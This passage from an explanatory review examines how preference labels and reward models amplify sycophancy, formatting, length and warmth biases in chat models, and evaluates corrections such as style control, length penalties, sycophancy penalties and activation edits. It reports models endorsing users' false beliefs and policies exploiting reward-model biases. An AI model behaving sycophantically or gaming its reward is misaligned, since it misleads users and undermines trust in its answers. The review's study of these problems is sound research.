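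A version of the same chat model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, was also more sycophantic than the model it started from. This comparison covers one pair of public models, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control how either was trained.

The 30% to 40% figure probably reflects more than a preference for agreement. The instruction to support the user may also have made answers more assertive or encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. In one of their prompt templates the user suggests the correct answer, and one of their example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour. If such prompts counted towards the total, some of the "sycophantic" scores were reasonable.

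The theory predicts little change where the gap is near zero. That fits the earlier test of an Anthropic preference model, in which stronger selection left the average rate of disempowering answers roughly unchanged.

### A few hundred labels for lists and bold text

Formatting is easier to study than agreement, because a researcher can add or remove it without rewriting the answer. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with 71,600 preference pairs and filtered out answers with bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs whose answers differed only in formatting, with the formatted one marked as preferred.

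They trained reward models on each mixture and tested them on 200 new pairs per format, in which the two answers again differed only in formatting. An unbiased model would choose the formatted answer half the time.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses bold text | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
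| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000 pairs) | Not tested alone | 79.5% |

About 100 pairs were enough to make the reward model prefer lists in seven cases out of ten. This preference was easy to learn in the experiment because only formatting could explain the added labels, and the filter had removed the examples that might have contradicted them. In ordinary data, a formatted answer also differs in content from the answer it is compared with, and it sometimes loses the comparison.

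Ordinary data can still produce a very consistent preference. In a public mixture of 700,000 pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined, 2.40% of preferred answers and 1.74% of rejected ones contained bold text. A reward model trained on that mixture chose the bold version in 95.5% of test pairs. That percentage measures how consistent the preference is, not how large, since a reward model that always scored bold text just 0.01 higher would choose it every time. But when the KL penalty coefficient β is small, even a tiny consistent gap can be enough for training to enlarge the bias.

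### How policies exploited the formatting

Zhang and colleagues next used the reward models to train chat models. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, ranked the answers with a reward model, and trained the Llama model with DPO on the best and worst. All four resulting models used more bold text and more lists than the original, including the one whose reward model was trained without added bold or list pairs. Adding those pairs generally made the increases larger.

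Zhang and colleagues conclude that filtering formatted answers out of the data doesn't remove the bias. Another explanation for the increase in lists is that the policy's formatted answers were also more complete. The unaltered reward model chose lists only 51% of the time when content was equal, so a preference for lists as such seems unlikely to explain the increase.

The researchers also compared offline DPO, which collects all the answers before training, with methods that collect and score new answers during training. They started from a model that used less formatting, to make the change easier to see. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with 60,000, and two more rounds increased it further. PPO also led to more formatting than offline DPO.

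New answers give the policy more chances to find answers the reward model scores highly, but the penalty may explain part of the difference. The iterative method replaced the reference model after each round, so each round's penalty applied only to movement since the last one. In the idealised formula, three such rounds with β at 0.1 would raise the share of flattering answers from 50% to 76%, then 91%, then 97%. A developer could report a modest penalty in every round and still produce a model far from the original. PPO started with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, against 0.1 for DPO, so that comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect either.

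These were small models, and Zhang and colleagues measured how often the formatting appeared, not whether it made the answers less useful.

### Rewarding warmth when warmth comes with agreement

Training can also increase a trait that the labels never rewarded, if the starting model tends to combine it with one they did. Suppose the labels reward only warmth, adding 0.113 to the reward of a warm answer, and half the starting model's answers are warm. If 40% of warm answers and 20% of the others endorse the user's false belief, 30% of all answers endorse it. After training with β at 0.1, 76% of answers are warm and 35% endorse the belief. Endorsement rises because it is more common in warm answers, which gives it a positive covariance with reward even though no rater preferred it.

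Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) examined whether warmer models also agree more with users in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The paper is the published version of the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, with a control experiment extended from two models to three. They took 1,617 real conversations containing 3,667 chatbot replies and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer tone, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations.

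| Questions | Extra errors after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Any of these, when the user sounds sad | 11.9 |
| Any of these, when the user states a false belief | 11.0 |
| Any of these, with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| Any of these, when the user defers to the model | 5.2 |

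The paper's summary gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school maths, except for one small model that scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. The warm answers were shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 points to 6.99. When Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of conditions. Using a system prompt to ask a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

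Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, which could teach a model to put harmony before honesty. Their experiments used no preference labels, so they don't test this.

### The objection that fine-tuning did the damage

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* challenges the link between warmth and errors. The researchers fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on conversations from the same source, ShareGPT, but included a version that kept the original tone. They also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples matching the test tasks. The table shows the changes in score, in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

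| Test | ShareGPT, original tone | ShareGPT, warm | Task-matched data, warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 | −0.7 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |
| Medical knowledge | −5.0 | −5.3 | 0.0 |
| School maths | −13.3 | −8.0 | −1.7 |
| Honesty under pressure | −3.3 | +5.0 | −15.0 |

In these models, training on ShareGPT without added warmth did as much harm as training on the warm version. This is a serious objection to blaming warmth for every error that follows warmth training.

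It doesn't fully explain the earlier results, though. Ibrahim and colleagues found no comparable loss from cold training on the same conversations, and their warm models kept their maths scores. The newer study used about ten times as many conversations and seems to have damaged its models more broadly, which could hide a smaller effect of tone. But a direct style may itself improve accuracy, which weakens the cold control. Repeating the original training without changing the tone of the replies would help settle this.

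The newer study also had little chance of detecting a rise in sycophancy, because the starting models already sided with the user about 94% to 96% of the time on its forced-choice test.

The last row of the table is harder to dismiss. It compares what a model states under pressure with its answer when asked neutrally. After warm training on task-matched data, the three models' neutral answers were nearly as accurate as before, but their honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. The test has only 125 questions, and this part of the study had no version in a neutral tone, so the cause isn't certain. The ShareGPT averages in that row combine a gain of more than 30 points for one model with losses for the others.

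In an experiment closer to preference training, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for empathy and added terms for length and response quality. In a single run on this one model, empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty under pressure fell and sycophancy increased slightly.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, also ask whether the harm comes from warmth or from the way researchers build the data. They report that warmth training makes models easier to manipulate into harmful answers, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in refusals. Cheung and Yang rewrote the user's side of the conversations as disagreeable and paired it with warm, calming replies. This gave the models examples of staying kind without giving in, and it reduced the problem across four models.

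### When warmth costs accuracy

Warmth and accuracy conflict most clearly when the right answer contradicts the user. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, the largest losses in accuracy came when users expressed false beliefs and sadness, a situation in which a person might also be tempted to soften the truth. Warmth should not make an answer worse when it changes only the opening line, as in a correct solution to a maths problem.

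*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* reports prompting experiments in which accuracy depended on where a model applied warmth. An instruction to be warm everywhere reduced GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. Asking for empathy on emotional content and directness on facts gave the best trivia score of the eight prompts and kept maths within about a point of the baseline. But results varied by model. The instruction to be warm everywhere halved a small Llama model's medical reasoning score but raised its maths score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the longer prompt encouraged it to work through the steps.

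Emotional messages can also make a model less accurate even if it hasn't been trained to be warmer. When the researchers added emotional remarks to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes pointed users to crisis support instead of answering.

In preference labels, whether rewarding kindness conflicts with rewarding correction depends on which answers raters see together. If raters compare a kind correction of the business plan with a blunt one, they can choose the kind answer and the user still learns about the error. But if the only kind answer is A, choosing it also rewards missing the error, and training will amplify both the kindness and the tendency to miss errors.

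## Correcting for style after labels are collected

Developers often notice a bias towards headings or flattery only after they have paid for the labels, or they inherit it with someone else's reward model. Many then try to remove the bias from the reward model or its scores instead of collecting new labels, which requires knowing how much a surface feature affects the score.

### Changing one feature at a time

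A direct test is to change a single surface feature of an answer and see whether raters and reward models react alike. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for length, structure (lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to show more of the feature, then rewrite the result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original, because GPT-4o tends to change other things when it rewrites, such as word choice, and both rewrites contain those changes. The method doesn't perfectly separate the feature from everything else. In the paper's example, the longer version of a sentence about exercise also mentions cortisol and a daily minimum of 30 minutes, so it adds facts and jargon as well as words.

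The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgements per pair, mostly through Prolific. For vagueness, which they tested on questions about language research, three of the researchers judged the pairs. They compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, an open collection of preference data.

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while raters chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models showed little preference either way, while raters preferred answers without it. The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as raters did, and chose sycophantic versions less often than raters. Three language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with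 about 50% for raters.

The reward models disagreed with the raters' majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon. Two unrelated sets of choices with the same averages would differ on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models did no better than chance on jargon.

Part of the disagreement comes from the raters. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report for length implies that all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the pairs with a clear winner. Three raters choosing at random would all agree on 25%, or fewer if they sometimes called a tie. No reward model could reliably match such labels pair by pair. The raters' overall preference for the shorter version is better evidence, because random votes would rarely favour one version two to one across all the pairs.

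### Traces in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues next examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these rates correspond to score gaps of 0.64 and 0.18.

A reward model can learn to favor jargon even when raters dislike it. In ordinary pairs of answers, technical vocabulary often accompanies expertise, and the answer that uses it wins slightly more than half the time. When the answers differ only in vocabulary, raters choose the technical one about one time in five. A reward model trained on the ordinary pairs has little evidence that raters preferred the expertise and not the vocabulary.

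On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with raters' choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of raters', but it matters more that the reward models, on average, favoured features that raters mildly disliked.

### Training on rewritten pairs

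To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation. They picked training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference label. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary pairs.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models choose it (points) | Change in disagreement with raters (points, 95% interval) |
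|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Average disagreement between reward models and raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The whole improvement came from vagueness and jargon, while disagreement on the other three features rose by an average of 1.7 points. The reward models already chose lists and flattery no more often than raters did, so a correction that made them choose these features even less often increased disagreement.

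The corrections hardly changed overall scores on RewardBench, which fell by about 0.9% when the researchers corrected for length, jargon and vagueness together. The researchers didn't train a chat model with the corrected reward models, so the effect on users is unknown.

A developer has to name the feature in advance and be able to detect it and add it. The method also assumes the original labels are correct. If A is labelled the winner for the business plan, the developer might add jargon to B and keep that label. The reward model would then learn to give jargon less weight, but it would still give a higher score to the answer that misses the error.

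### Style terms in a ranking

LMArena corrects its rankings without retraining anything. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site when it was called Chatbot Arena, describes how style control adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. The z terms measure how the answers differ in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Each γ is the estimated effect of one of these differences on the vote. The ranking uses only the strengths, so it excludes the estimated effects of style.

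For each style feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), and then normalises the result. Twenty extra tokens (words or parts of words) therefore count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. If the normalised differences have a standard deviation of one, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of otherwise even contests. A model that wins 60% of its contests with that length advantage would win about 54% without it. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS controlled for length as well as formatting. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for long answers, or for something else they contain.

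When LMSYS applied all four style controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These changes show that style affected the ranking. They don't show that the new ranking is more accurate, because LMSYS had no independent measure of which answers were better.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to emoji and tone, which a language model classifies. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers did so 54% of the time. Arena suggests that the negative answers probably won because some users ask a model to "roast" them. In those cases, correcting for tone would lower the score of the model that did what the user asked.

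### Separating length from quality

The simplest correction inside a reward model is a fixed length penalty. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) includes in its comparisons a penalty that subtracts 0.001 × length from the reward. If length is measured in tokens, 300 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.3 points, most of the 0.41 gap in the business-plan example. The developer has to choose a single multiplier that suits every prompt.

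Other methods estimate the effect of length from the data. *CoLD* (2025) lists several:

- Two networks learn together, one to judge what the user wants and the other to capture the length bias.
- A reward model separates a length score from a quality score and recombines them differently for each prompt.
- A developer subtracts the average reward of answers of similar length, sometimes with more weight on the closest lengths.

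The size of the problem is easier to establish than the benefit of correcting it. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, an ordinary reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.533, although the paper says the training data contained no explicit preference for length. The paper also reports that correcting for length didn't reduce the trained model's reasoning or knowledge. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that its own method, which tries to stop the features people prefer from shifting during training, shortened answers more than either a length penalty or a version of DPO with a length term.

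Corrections that subtract an average can fail because they pool different prompts. Suppose essay requests get 800-word answers with an average reward of 2, and quick questions get 100-word answers with an average reward of 0. Suppose also that length doesn't affect reward among answers to the same prompt. A pooled correction would still subtract 2/700 points per word, so an essay 100 words longer than another would lose an extra 0.29 points. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so this error affects what the policy learns.

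*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in a published correction based on weighted averages. Across five reward models, the correction cut the average pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of general requests. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of them length mattered more than before the correction. Using one of the corrected models to select answers to school maths problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

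### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction aimed at sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty λ from any answer that endorses a user's false belief. With m₁ and m₀ as the average values of exp(r/β) for endorsing and correcting answers, as in the analysis of how training amplifies bias, the penalty is:

λ = max(0, β × ln(m₁/m₀))

The penalty λ is the smallest one that stops training from increasing the share of endorsing answers. Of all the policies that don't increase that share, it gives the one closest to the policy ordinary training would have produced. If every endorsing answer to the business plan scores 0.41 higher than every correcting one, λ is 0.41 for any β. The share of answers that miss the error then stays at 50% instead of rising to 98%.

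When scores vary, the penalty λ depends on β. In the earlier example of a few excellent corrections, λ is 0.37 when β is 10. It is zero when β is 2, because the stronger optimisation already favours the corrections.

The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that starts out agreeing with half of all false beliefs will still do so. Calculating λ for every prompt would also take a lot of computation. Shapira and colleagues suggest one penalty for all prompts with a false belief, but this only holds the average steady, and sycophancy could still rise on some prompts.

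During training, the developer needs to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Many users only imply a belief, and an answer can endorse it by leaving something out, as answer A does. A policy could also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their formula in training, so its benefits and drawbacks are unmeasured. They do cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

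### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers h that it computes just before it gives a score. They feed it answers that differ in one feature, such as verbose and concise versions of the same correct solution, and average the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p. They then subtract the part of h that lies along it:

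h_new = h − α(p · h)p

With α at 1, the edit removes that part completely. The method, called mechanistic reward shaping, needs examples that isolate the bias but no retraining. One test used only 293 prompts to find the direction for length.

They tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and found these biases:

- Length. An older model favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a verbose correct one.
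- Uncertainty. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that phrase to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
- Position. The order of the options affected scores in every model.
- Agreement. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise got right.
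- Writing style. Scores depended weakly on how closely an answer resembled the output of particular language models.

The edit reduced the biases for length and uncertainty, and position bias in some models. When each reward model chose among 64 answers to school maths problems, the length edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The edits for length and position each lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this no significant loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to five points, about the spread among the top five models on that benchmark.

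A stronger edit isn't always better. One test measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. Fully removing the direction raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in one model but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in another, where the direction evidently also contained useful information about when confidence was justified.

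The edit did not correct the bias toward agreeing with users. Reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or did other damage. A reward model that penalized all agreement would be no use to someone whose arithmetic was correct.

### When length and formatting have value

The main objection to all these corrections is that a longer or better organised answer may be more useful. LMSYS concedes this about its own method. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and better, and the regression may attribute its value to style. In the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models favoured lists about as much as raters did, so training against lists corrected a preference that wasn't wrong by the raters' standard.

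A developer can answer the objection by holding quality fixed when estimating the effect of style. In an invented example, a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and an extra 0.2 points for a long one. Of the long answers, 80% are correct, compared with 40% of the short ones. Long answers therefore score 0.6 points more on average, but 0.4 of that comes from being correct more often.

| Answer | Original reward | After subtracting 0.6 for length | After subtracting 0.2 for length |
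|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Short, correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Long, wrong | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Short, wrong | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Subtracting the whole score difference between long and short answers creates a bias against long answers that is twice as large as the original bias. Subtracting only the difference among equally correct answers removes the bias. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a study of training on maths problems, makes the second correction by subtracting the length trend within correct answers and within incorrect ones, leaving the gap between the two groups unchanged. It also found that the policy's answers became longer or shorter depending on the strength of the correction.

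This reply works when someone can check which answers are correct. Advice on a business or a family quarrel is harder to check, so developers usually try to match raters' choices instead, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Their raters chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so a reward model that matched them perfectly would often reward sycophancy.

### When the bias moves to another feature

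A correction for length can shorten answers as intended but also make them less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model and three strengths of length penalty, running each four times. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest value, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, the Llama model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

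They call this reward bias substitution. Hedging adds words, and reward models tend to give it lower scores, so a policy trained with a length penalty can reduce the penalty and raise its score by hedging less. That could explain the extra confidence. The loss of accuracy may also arise because shorter responses leave less room to work out an answer. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

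Length penalties might also encourage agreement. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt, apparently because explaining why someone is wrong takes more space. In the training experiment, however, the penalty didn't significantly change sycophancy.

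A test on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four constructed cases that have the same reward model, correction and test results, but different starting policies. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, the correction improves the answers in two cases, though in one of them it also has a side effect on another feature. In the third case it shifts the bias to another feature without improving the answers, and in the fourth it makes them worse without such a shift. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. They recommend running the corrected reward model with at least two different starting models and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers.

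### Correction compared with better labels

None of these studies compares chat models produced by correcting a reward model with those produced by relabelling its data on the same budget. The nearest evidence comes from Fein and colleagues' tests of newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers. Several of these models penalised verbosity, so curation can overcorrect, just as a penalty can. The length edit reduced the remaining bias without new labels. Comparing the newer models with the older one doesn't show how much the curation achieved, because they differed in much besides their data.

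Relabelling can be very effective when a developer knows which labels are wrong, as the swapped refusals on LMArena showed. Shapira and colleagues argue that removing human bias at the source is often infeasible, which is a fair point about a dataset whose raters are no longer available. Testing for a bias is cheap in either case. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per judgement, so collecting three judgements on each of 100 pairs cost $300 per feature.

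Style correction works best on near-ties, where the content is equally good and only the headings differ. Subtracting the effect of the headings restores the tie, so the developer can keep the contested pairs. In the business-plan case, the labels give A a lead of 0.41. If 95 of 100 raters would choose B after checking the revenue, B should lead by 2.94. Producing that lead would take a style penalty of 3.35 points, which in other pairs could make a plain wrong answer beat a polished correct one. A few labels from people who had checked the revenue would give the developer information that a style adjustment can't.
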